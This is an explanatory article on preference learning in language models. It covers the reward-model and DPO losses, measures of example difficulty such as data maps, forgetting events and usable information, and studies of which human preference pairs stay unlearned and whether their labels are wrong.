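# Which human preference judgments language models fail to learn, and whether safety suffers

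## Preference pairs and what it means to learn one

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgments that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on these comparisons. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, gives this as one of the core reasons the method works.

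This stage gives chat assistants much of their tone and much of their readiness to refuse dangerous requests. But for some pairs, the trained model still favours the response that the annotator rejected. These failures would be a safety problem if they fell mostly on refusals, or on judgments that only a minority of annotators share, but only a nuisance if they were spread evenly across the data. Telling these cases apart requires careful definitions of a preference pair and of what counts as having learned one.

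### How annotators label a pair

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert gives a simple example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen response explains that air scatters the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The rejected response vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere and ends with "it's basically just physics". "Chosen" only means better than the other response, and both may be wrong.

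*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced the HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") by chatting with models built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful response, so training for harmlessness requires reversing that label. Workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and were not expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Workers also rated how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so training does not distinguish a mild preference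 from a strong one. When Anthropic's own researchers judged a sample of pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Five public datasets recur in the research, and they differ in who did the judging:

- HH-RLHF: crowdworkers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.
- UltraFeedback: a model, GPT-4, scored four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions, which yields some 340,000 pairs, as Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, describe.
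- PKU-SafeRLHF: people and a model worked together on 166,800 comparisons, many of which rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, according to Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*; *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4.
- MultiPref: four people compared the responses in each of 10,000 pairs, with ties allowed.
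- HelpSteer2: three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5, across 12,000 pairs.

The descriptions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for which Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' votes in both datasets. Most public datasets contain only one vote per pair or the majority's verdict, which hides any disagreement.

Some of this data is old for the field, but researchers have little else. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Researchers therefore largely have to infer what commercial developers' models fail to learn from private data.

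### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

To train on labels like these, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

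Here sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the margin, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A reward model is a model that supplies these scores. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a layer that outputs a single number at the end of a response. They then adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

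loss = −log sigmoid( reward margin )

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The margin is 1, the predicted probability of the label is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the margin is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Each pair pushes on the model with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability. That strength is 0.27 when the order is right by a margin of 1, 0.73 when it is wrong by the same margin, and under 0.05 once the margin reaches 3. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so in theory those are the ones it should fix.

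Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. It ignores the size of the margin between the scores, which also carries information. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward model agreed with the labels at each margin. On helpfulness data, agreement rose almost exactly as the sigmoid predicts. About a quarter of pairs with a margin of 1 therefore carry the opposite label, and a well-fitted model should misorder them, so a model can misorder some pairs without being defective.

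### Direct preference optimization

In RLHF, the reward model then scores new answers from the language model. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise those scores, while a penalty of strength β (beta) keeps it close to where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO), which has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model.

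The derivation rests on a known result. For any reward function, the model that best trades reward against the penalty gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for r. The reward of a response then equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a pair:

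loss = −log sigmoid( β log[ p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ] − β log[ p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole response, and p₀ is the probability given by the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The first term acts as the score of the chosen response. It is positive if training has made that response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The second term scores the rejected response in the same way. The difference between the two scores is the reward margin, and the loss is computed from this margin exactly as it is for a reward model.

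β sets how far the probabilities must move to satisfy the loss. With β at 0.1, the log-probabilities of the two responses have to shift by 10 relative to each other to produce a margin of 1; with β at 0.5, a shift of 2 is enough. A high β thus keeps the model near the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the same weighting by wrongness as before. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

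The loss depends only on the difference between the terms, so it can decrease even while the chosen response becomes less probable. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows this in a training run on Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the margin widens because the probability of the rejected response falls faster.

Lambert lists several models from late 2025, including Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, whose developers used DPO or a closely related method. He thinks most well-resourced labs get better peak results with other methods. Findings about DPO therefore apply directly to open models like these, but less certainly to the strongest commercial models.

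### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the language model gives the chosen response the higher probability. One might expect it to match reward accuracy, at least under DPO, where both numbers come from the same model. It need not. Reward accuracy under DPO compares how far each response has moved since the start of training, and ranking accuracy compares where the two responses ended up. Two invented pairs make the difference plain:

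| | Pair A, chosen | Pair A, rejected | Pair B, chosen | Pair B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −60 | −50 | −50 | −60 |
| Log-probability after training | −58 | −53 | −54 | −61 |
| Score (β = 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

In Pair A the scores are in the right order, with a margin of 0.5, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.47. But the trained model still gives the rejected response about 150 times the probability of the chosen one, because the reference model favored the rejected response so strongly. In Pair B the scores are in the wrong order, and the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability solely because the reference model already favored it.

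In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, since a model generates text from its probabilities and not from their ratio to a reference model's. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality, though, and length is one reason for caution. Every extra word lowers the probability of a response, and chosen responses tend to be longer, so a model can fail a pair for reasons that have little to do with the judgment behind it. They also report a version that corrects for length, but it is unclear how to generate text from the corrected probabilities.

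Under RLHF, reward accuracy describes the reward model, while ranking accuracy describes a separate network, the language model that reinforcement learning produces.

An unlearned pair is one that the trained model still orders against its label under a given measure. Pair A, for example, is unlearned when measured by probabilities but learned when measured by scores.

### Training pairs, new pairs and behaviour

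"Learned" is also ambiguous in a second way, because it can depend on which pairs the model is tested on. A model may correctly order a pair from its own training data. This seems a minimal requirement, since the model was trained on the label, and it proves little, since a large model can memorise labels without picking up the reason for them.

A model may also correctly order pairs it never trained on. To test this, researchers hold some pairs out of training; Bai and colleagues typically held out 5%. Success on these pairs means the model has learned something general about the judgments. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Cui and colleagues report an accuracy of 71% for their own reward model and 72% for a much larger one from Meta, so both models misorder nearly three in ten held-out pairs. The models may not be responsible for all of these errors, since Anthropic's researchers matched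 the crowdworkers' choices only 63% of the time.

A model can also be judged by the answers it writes itself. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which people, or another model acting as judge, prefer its answer to that of a baseline model. For a safety pair, in which the responses differ in harm, the natural test is whether the model refuses the harmful request. How a model ranks two given responses only loosely constrains what it writes. Even the likelier response in Pair A has a probability of about one in 10^23, so the model will practically never write either of them word for word. What it does write depends on a vast number of other responses that nobody labelled. Chen and colleagues point out that a strong classifier of preference data could maximise ranking accuracy but might not write good text at all. Finding misordered refusals in a training set therefore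 does not by itself show that the model complies with harmful requests.

### When training stops

Bai and colleagues typically trained their reward models for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, and Lambert describes this as the usual practice. Training is kept this short because with more passes a model starts to overfit, which means it fits the quirks of its training pairs and gets worse on new ones. In a single pass, each pair contributes to only one update.

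Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO for five passes over HH-RLHF. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, which is where a developer would sensibly stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy on the training data improved substantially only far past that point, when the model was already overfitting. "Never learned" therefore means not learned by the time training normally ends. The model would learn many of these pairs with further passes, but it would get worse at everything else.

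## Measuring how hard an example is

A list of the pairs that remain unlearned at the end of training does not show whether the model came close, whether it ordered a pair correctly for a while and then lost it, or whether the label was worth learning. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers studying classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an image or a text, developed more detailed measures. Researchers now apply several of these to preference pairs. The measures show how hard an example is for a model but not why, so a label error and a sincere minority judgment can get the same value.

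### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced the data map, a plot of training examples by how a model handled each one over the course of training. After every epoch, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the example's label. If there are E epochs and p₁ to p_E are these probabilities, the map uses three statistics:

confidence μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

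variability σ = √( [ (p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)² ] / E )

correctness = (number of epochs in which the model predicts the label) / E

Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Both use the recorded label even if it is wrong, so a model that assigns high probability to a different label has low confidence in this sense.

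The map shows variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Most examples are at the top left, with high confidence and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy-to-learn. Hard-to-learn examples are at the bottom left, because the model gives their label a low probability throughout training. Ambiguous examples are further right, because the probability of their label varies widely from epoch to epoch. The regions have no fixed borders, and an example's region can change with the model.

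To find out what each region contributes, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on a third of the data at a time. One of their datasets was WinoGrande, about 40,000 sentences with a blank that takes common sense to fill. They tested the results on held-out WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a similar test that other researchers wrote independently:

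| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the independent test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models trained on the easiest third did worse than models trained on a random third, and models trained on the ambiguous third did better on the independent test than models trained on the full dataset. Training on ambiguous examples from three other datasets brought similar gains on independent tests. The researchers ranked the examples by one statistic at a time, so the ambiguous and hard-to-learn thirds may overlap.

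However, when the researchers trained the model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less, it did no better than chance, while random subsets of the same size still worked until they became tiny. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples made training work again. Easy examples thus seem to get learning started, though most add little afterwards.

### Carrying the map over to preference pairs

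The map carries over because training a reward model is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, and logistic regression is a standard two-label classifier. The Bradley-Terry probability, sigmoid(reward margin), takes the place of the classifier's probability, and one can record it at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Three invented pairs, measured at five checkpoints, show the main patterns:

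| | Probability of the label | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair C | 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 5 of 5 |
| Pair D | 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Pair E | 0.20, 0.80, 0.35, 0.75, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2 of 5 |

Pair C is easy-to-learn, Pair D is hard-to-learn and Pair E is ambiguous. At the last checkpoint, D and E both have a probability below 0.5, so a count based on final scores would list both as unlearned. The map separates them. D's probability never came close to 0.5, whereas E would have counted as learned if training had stopped one checkpoint earlier.

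Variability doesn't distinguish steady improvement from random fluctuation, because the formula ignores the order of the values. Pair C's five values improve steadily and have a variability of 0.15, but they would have the same variability in a random order.

Two features of preference training complicate the transfer. Reward models usually train for only one epoch, so researchers can't average over epochs and have to run every pair through several checkpoints from that epoch instead. Under DPO, every pair starts at exactly 0.5 because the model still matches the reference model. A pair can also look learned on the map but be unlearned when measured by probabilities, as Pair A is.

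Real preference data looks less tidy than the three invented pairs. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, averaged each training pair's raw reward margin over several epochs on three datasets. Most pairs stayed near a margin of zero, so the reward models had learned little about them. The models' confident predictions followed length. In the overwhelming majority of confident errors, the model scored the longer response higher when the label favoured the shorter one. A pair can therefore sit low on the map because the model relies on a crude shortcut, rather than because the label is wrong.

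In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied the same formulas for mean and spread to ten separate reward models instead of ten checkpoints. Each model trained on HH-RLHF with the pairs in a different order. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin, even though every model had trained on those labels. The researchers then sorted held-out pairs by average margin and had GPT-4 judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Most labels in the lowest group therefore look wrong, provided that GPT-4's judgments are accurate and don't just reflect biases it shares with the reward models.

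Their published examples include an easy safety pair. A user asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one supplies an address. The average margin was 9.16, which amounts to near certainty. A pair with a refusal can therefore be among the easiest in a dataset, though one example doesn't show how often refusals are this easy.

Positions on maps of different datasets are hard to compare because noise in one part of a dataset can lower a model's confidence on correctly labelled pairs elsewhere. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped a growing share of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on the results. Accuracy held up fairly well until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels, but the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. This drift was faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback, and they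 suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with.

### Forgetting, early error and usable information

Other measures of difficulty differ from the data map in what they count and in when they count it.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when a model misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the last time the example came up. To rank examples, they treated any that the model never learned as forgotten infinitely often. By this count, Pair C has no forgetting events, Pair E has two, and Pair D goes to the top of the ranking. The examples with high counts are therefore those near the border between labels and those that the model never gets right.

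On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, 31% of the images were never forgotten in any of five training runs. Removing the least forgotten 30% of the dataset left accuracy about the same. When the researchers replaced 20% of the labels at random, the wrongly labelled images were among the most forgotten. Correctly labelled images with unusual features were also among the most forgotten. In single-pass preference training, researchers can detect forgetting only by re-testing old pairs during training.

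*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposes two scores that can be computed within the first few epochs of training. The error norm, EL2N, is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. For a preference pair with label probability P, it equals √2 × (1 − P), so it is proportional to how strongly the pair pushes on a reward model. The gradient norm, GraNd, measures how much training on the example would change the model's parameters. It limits how much one training step on that example can alter the loss on any other example, so an example with a small gradient cannot matter much at that moment. An example with a large gradient may also matter little, because gradients from different examples can cancel out.

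A single early reading is unreliable, as Pair E shows. Its error norm is 1.13 at the first checkpoint, the highest of the three pairs, and 0.28 at the second, the lowest. To get more reliable scores, Paul and colleagues averaged over ten training runs. With averaged scores from early in training, they could discard the easier half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. When they kept only 40% of the data, the best selection also left out about 500 images with the highest scores, and it left out more when they randomised 10% of the labels. An earlier version of their paper reported that gradient norms also worked before any training, but a software bug had caused that result.

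Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, asked instead how much the input helps a model to predict the label. They fine-tuned one model on the full inputs and another on empty inputs, so that the second could learn only how common each label is. The pointwise usable information of an example, measured in bits, is

PVI = log₂ P(label, given the input) − log₂ P(label, given nothing)

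If the chosen response is equally likely to come first or second, a model that isn't shown the pair gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. PVI for a preference pair is then 1 + log₂ P, which is 0.93 bits when P is 0.95, zero when P is 0.5, and −0.74 bits when P is 0.30. A negative value means that the model did worse on the pair than it would have by guessing.

Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI on held-out examples, so it is close to a measure of a pair's difficulty, meaning a high loss under models that were not trained on that pair. A data map measures something slightly different, because the model trains on the mapped examples and may memorise a difficult one until it looks easy. Studies of preference data also use validation loss, which likewise comes from models trained on other pairs, and the learned step, which is the point in training from which a model orders a pair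 correctly.

Measuring usable information after removing part of the input can also expose shortcuts. In a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, the text contained 0.72 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of 50 potentially offensive words alone contained 0.49 bits. Many of the examples were easy because they contained a slur, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that subtler hate speech may go undetected. So even when a safety label is easy for a model to predict, the model may not have learned the judgment behind it.

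One proxy for difficulty requires no training run. *CAMEL* (2026) had a language model, Qwen3-14B, pick the better response and recorded how much more probable its verdict was than the alternative. Accuracy rose steadily with this gap on three preference datasets. But the gap measures the model's certainty in its own verdict, not in the label, so a pair that the model gets confidently wrong looks easy.

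Researchers tend to call an example "difficult" under any of these measures, but the measures can pick out different examples. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods meant to select the hardest 30% of a dataset, one based on low confidence during training and the other on distance from typical examples. Their selections overlapped by little more than the 30% expected by chance. Whether a kind of judgment counts as "difficult" therefore depends on the measure used.

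### Why rare examples may need memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical argument against dropping low-confidence labels, even when the model does well on everything else without them. It treats each class of data as a mixture of many subpopulations, just as pictures of birds include many species seen from many angles. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail are rare. Any dataset drawn from such a mixture will contain some subpopulations with only one example.

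Suppose that the model cannot work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data. It can then get the example right only by memorising it. Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i, when trained on all the data) − P(correct on i, when trained on all the data except i)

Whether memorising helps depends on how common the subpopulation really is. If the dataset has n examples and the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, the model will see it again, and the memorised label will help. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the label is close to useless. A single example isn't enough to tell which is true, so to get the useful rare cases right, a learner must memorise the useless ones too.

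Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not fitting rare examples. He draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. With ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of around 15%.

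The follow-up paper *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) supports the theory with an experiment on images. Networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that clearly improved accuracy on similar test images. The researchers conclude that limiting memorisation reduces accuracy more on under-represented groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features that a model has memorised separately.

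If preferences also have a long tail, then training for a single pass and stopping before the model overfits would mainly leave out one-off judgments. The model would then do worse on unusual safety cases and for small groups. This is an inference, however, and Feldman's argument is strongest when labels are nearly free of noise, a condition that preference data fits poorly. With noise, the accuracy lost by not fitting a one-off example is multiplied by the probability that its label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If those probabilities are 75% and 25%, the loss is halved. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors can make a model worse when noise is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers,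 so the case for memorising every odd label in HH-RLHF is much weaker than in Feldman's example.

### What ends up in the hard-to-learn region

Training on an example moves the model towards that example's label, while training on similar examples moves it towards theirs. The model's confidence in an example's label stays low when the other examples have the stronger effect. This can happen whether the label is good or bad.

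Wrong labels are the best-documented cause. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy, and after retraining, the model's confidence on those examples was low. They then trained a simple detector to find mislabelled examples from confidence alone and ran it on the original data. Two of the researchers re-labelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign, but the researchers found no problem with a quarter to a third of the flagged examples.

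Models have low confidence on rare cases because the training data contains few similar examples. The images with the highest scores in Paul and colleagues' work included odd angles and unusual backgrounds as well as wrong labels. In a hate-speech dataset where only about 10% of posts were hateful, Du and colleagues found that selecting hard-to-learn examples favoured the hateful ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that ranking examples by how much a model had to memorise them doesn't separate useful rare examples from useless or mislabelled ones. Separating them requires measuring whether an example improves predictions on other cases.

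Contested cases can produce the same pattern without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that 70% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, and that the dataset contains one vote per pair. A well-fitted model gives A a probability of about 0.70. If the single vote comes from the other 30% of annotators, the label is B, and the model keeps giving it about 0.30 across checkpoints. Pair D behaves this way. In SNLI, where several people labelled each example in the development set, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that low confidence often went with disagreement between annotators. Variability added little to confidence as a predictor of agreement. The effect should be larger on data maps of subjective labels.

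The share of hard examples that are mislabeled varies by dataset. On WinoGrande, whose makers had checked the labels carefully, the hard-to-learn third was good training data, so it cannot have been mostly errors. On HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues split the training pairs into tenths by average margin. Reward models trained on either of the two lowest tenths alone did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved the models. These subsets are smaller and more extreme than a third of WinoGrande, but the contrast still suggests that the lowest-margin pairs in a preference dataset are mislabeled much more often than WinoGrande's hard examples.

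Finding out why an example is hard requires information from outside the training run. Having two researchers re-label examples works for WinoGrande, where a blank usually has one right answer, but for preferences it may show only that the researchers disagree with the annotator. A label is an error if its annotator would withdraw it on reflection, so the best test is to ask that annotator again. Collecting several votes per pair would show whether others share the judgment. Most public preference datasets allow neither check.

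### The Alignment Data Map

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, use the format of the data map to plot response scores rather than to track a model during training. For each prompt, they score all the available responses and plot the average score, which they call quality, and the variance of the scores, which they call variability.

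If two responses score a and b, the variance is ((a − b)/2)², so low variability on the Alignment Data Map means that the two scores are close. On Swayamdipta and colleagues' map, low variability means that the probability the model gave the label hardly changed during training. Pair D has low variability in that second sense, but it could be anywhere on the Alignment Data Map.

The scores can come from a language model judge, a reward model, or a comparison with a reference answer, for which Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o. They set aside the third of prompts with the highest variance and split the rest by quality. They prefer the third with high average quality and low variance, on the theory that a model learns more from a choice between two good answers than from a choice between a good answer and a bad one.

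Training on this 33% of the data can match or beat training on the full dataset. The effect is strongest with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. Llama-3-8B trained with SimPO on the selected third of UltraFeedback won 25.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, against 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. When the same model was trained with DPO, the selected third scored 17.7% and the full dataset 18.2%, and the full dataset also did better on the two other benchmarks. With Mistral-7B and DPO, the selected third did better on one of the three benchmarks. On a smaller dataset with human labels, win rates for the selected third and the full data differed by little more than a percentage point.

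The researchers used GPT-4o both to write reference answers and to grade some of the results, so the evaluation may be partly circular. But selection with a separate reward model did even better on AlpacaEval, at 27.6%, so resemblance to GPT-4o cannot fully explain the results. These benchmarks all measure general helpfulness, and none tests refusals or the values of particular groups.

Lee and colleagues also use the scores to look for annotation errors. For each prompt, they compute the cosine similarity between their scores and the dataset's ratings of the responses, and they treat a low value as a sign of a bad label. One example is a prompt requesting only the name of the person who sings a song in the film *Overboard*. Their score is 1.0 for the correct answer, LaVern Baker, and 0.22 or less for the other three responses. UltraFeedback's rating was 2.75 for the correct answer and 3.25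 for a response that named Cher and went on to other questions.

The measure convincingly identifies this error, but it is imprecise. The similarity in that example is 0.67, and swapping the two ratings so that the correct answer ranks first raises it only to 0.73. Most of the gap between 0.67 and 1 arises because UltraFeedback's ratings are close together while the new scores are far apart. A low value can therefore flag a prompt even when both sets of scores agree on the best response.

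To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the 1% of UltraFeedback with the lowest similarity, once with the original labels and once with labels derived from their own scores. Under DPO, the new labels raised the win rate on the MT-Bench benchmark from 25.6% to 28.8%, though the average grade fell slightly. Under SimPO, the win rate dropped from 30.9% to 28.1%. No human checked the flagged labels, so the share that were real errors is unknown. A reference answer from a single model works well for a fact such as a singer's name, but for value judgments, the method marks an annotator's sincere preference as a likely mistake if GPT-4o would not give the preferred answer.

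## Which pairs stay unlearned, and what is wrong with them

Two studies look directly at the preference pairs that models fail to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* by tracking how long models take to order held-out pairs correctly. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured what stays unlearned in *SEAL* by counting the pairs that a reward model still misordered after training on them. Both studies found many failures, but Gao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the limits of the model, while Revel and colleagues attribute them mainly to the data.

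### A consistent learning order

Gao and colleagues trained their models with DPO. If m(t) is a pair's reward margin after t updates, the learned step is the point after which this margin stays above a threshold δ for the rest of training:

learned step = the smallest s such that m(t) > δ for every t > s

They set δ to 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.60 for the label. If the invented Pairs C, D and E from the data-map example were held-out pairs, Pair C would count as learned after the first of its five checkpoints. Pairs D and E finish below the threshold, so both would get the last step by default, although D's probability hardly moved and E's swung widely.

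Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is expensive. Validation loss is a cheaper substitute. The researchers split the dataset in half at random, train a model on one half, and compute the usual DPO loss on each pair in the other half:

validation loss = −log sigmoid( margin under a model trained on the other half )

They repeat this with three random splits, which takes six models, and average the three losses for each pair.

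One test of whether difficulty is consistent followed 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback through 40 training runs, with four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters each trained on ten different subsets of the data. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and pairs learned late in one run tended to be learned late in the others. Average learned step and average validation loss also ranked the pairs very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 for each model, where 1 would mean the same order.

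Difficulty in this sense therefore depends mostly on the pair itself, and little on the random seed or the other pairs in the training data. The cause is still unknown, because a model would learn a mislabelled pair late in all 40 runs just as reliably as one that requires hard arithmetic.

Gao and colleagues also read some pairs from Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs. In the three easiest, the rejected response is in a childish voice full of giggling and bouncing. Pairs near the 60th percentile of difficulty have correct labels but require skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The researchers judge two of the three hardest pairs to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, and the rejected response supplies it, while the chosen response goes on to write a travel essay. In the other, the chosen response has the same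 childish voice as the rejected responses in the easiest pairs. These labels contradict a pattern in other pairs, which would make them hard for any model that had learned the pattern. Three examples per level are too few to show how common each problem is.

### Failures that remain after training on HH-RLHF

Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus HH-RLHF. Both have 435 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The earlier model matched 57% of the labels on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, and the later one matched 74%.

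The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless. They counted it as preferring the more helpful response, or the more harmless one if the two tied on helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of the pairs, so the agreement rates below can only refer to the other 27%.

| Order before training on HH-RLHF | Order after | Share of pairs | Labeller agrees with the human label |
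|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The later model gains 17 points overall, getting 26% of the pairs newly right and 8% newly wrong. It still misorders about two-fifths of the pairs that the earlier model misordered. In total, it leaves 26% of the pairs unlearned. Wang and colleagues found a similar share, 25%, on the same dataset with ten other reward models, so the result is probably not peculiar to this small model.

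### How to tell the causes apart

A model could fail to learn a pair because of at least five different problems, and each should lead to a different result when researchers re-examine the annotator's judgment, the responses or the model.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Label error | The same annotator judges the pair again without seeing the recorded label | The annotator now reliably picks the other response |
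| No real preference | The same annotator judges the pair several times | The choice changes from one occasion to the next |
| Near-tie | Careful judges rate how much the responses differ, with ties allowed | They see little or no difference |
| Shortcut | Researchers even out length, tone and formatting but keep the content | The model's order changes to match the label |
| Model too weak | A larger model trains on the same data | It correctly orders held-out pairs that the smaller model got wrong |

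If annotators genuinely disagreed, each would be consistent over time, but different annotators would choose different responses. The causes can also combine. For example, annotators make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, and a model that cannot judge the content may use length instead.

No study appears to have run all of these tests on the same pairs. The evidence for each cause comes from different datasets and models, so it cannot show what share of the unlearned pairs each cause explains.

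### Label errors

In SEAL, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that stayed misordered, against 86% of those that both reward models ordered correctly. So GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model tend to disagree with the human label on the same pairs, even though different organisations trained them. SEAL also found that misordering was more likely when the rejected response had good traits, such as eloquence, or the chosen response had bad ones, such as sexually explicit content. One would expect both findings if many of the human labels were wrong.

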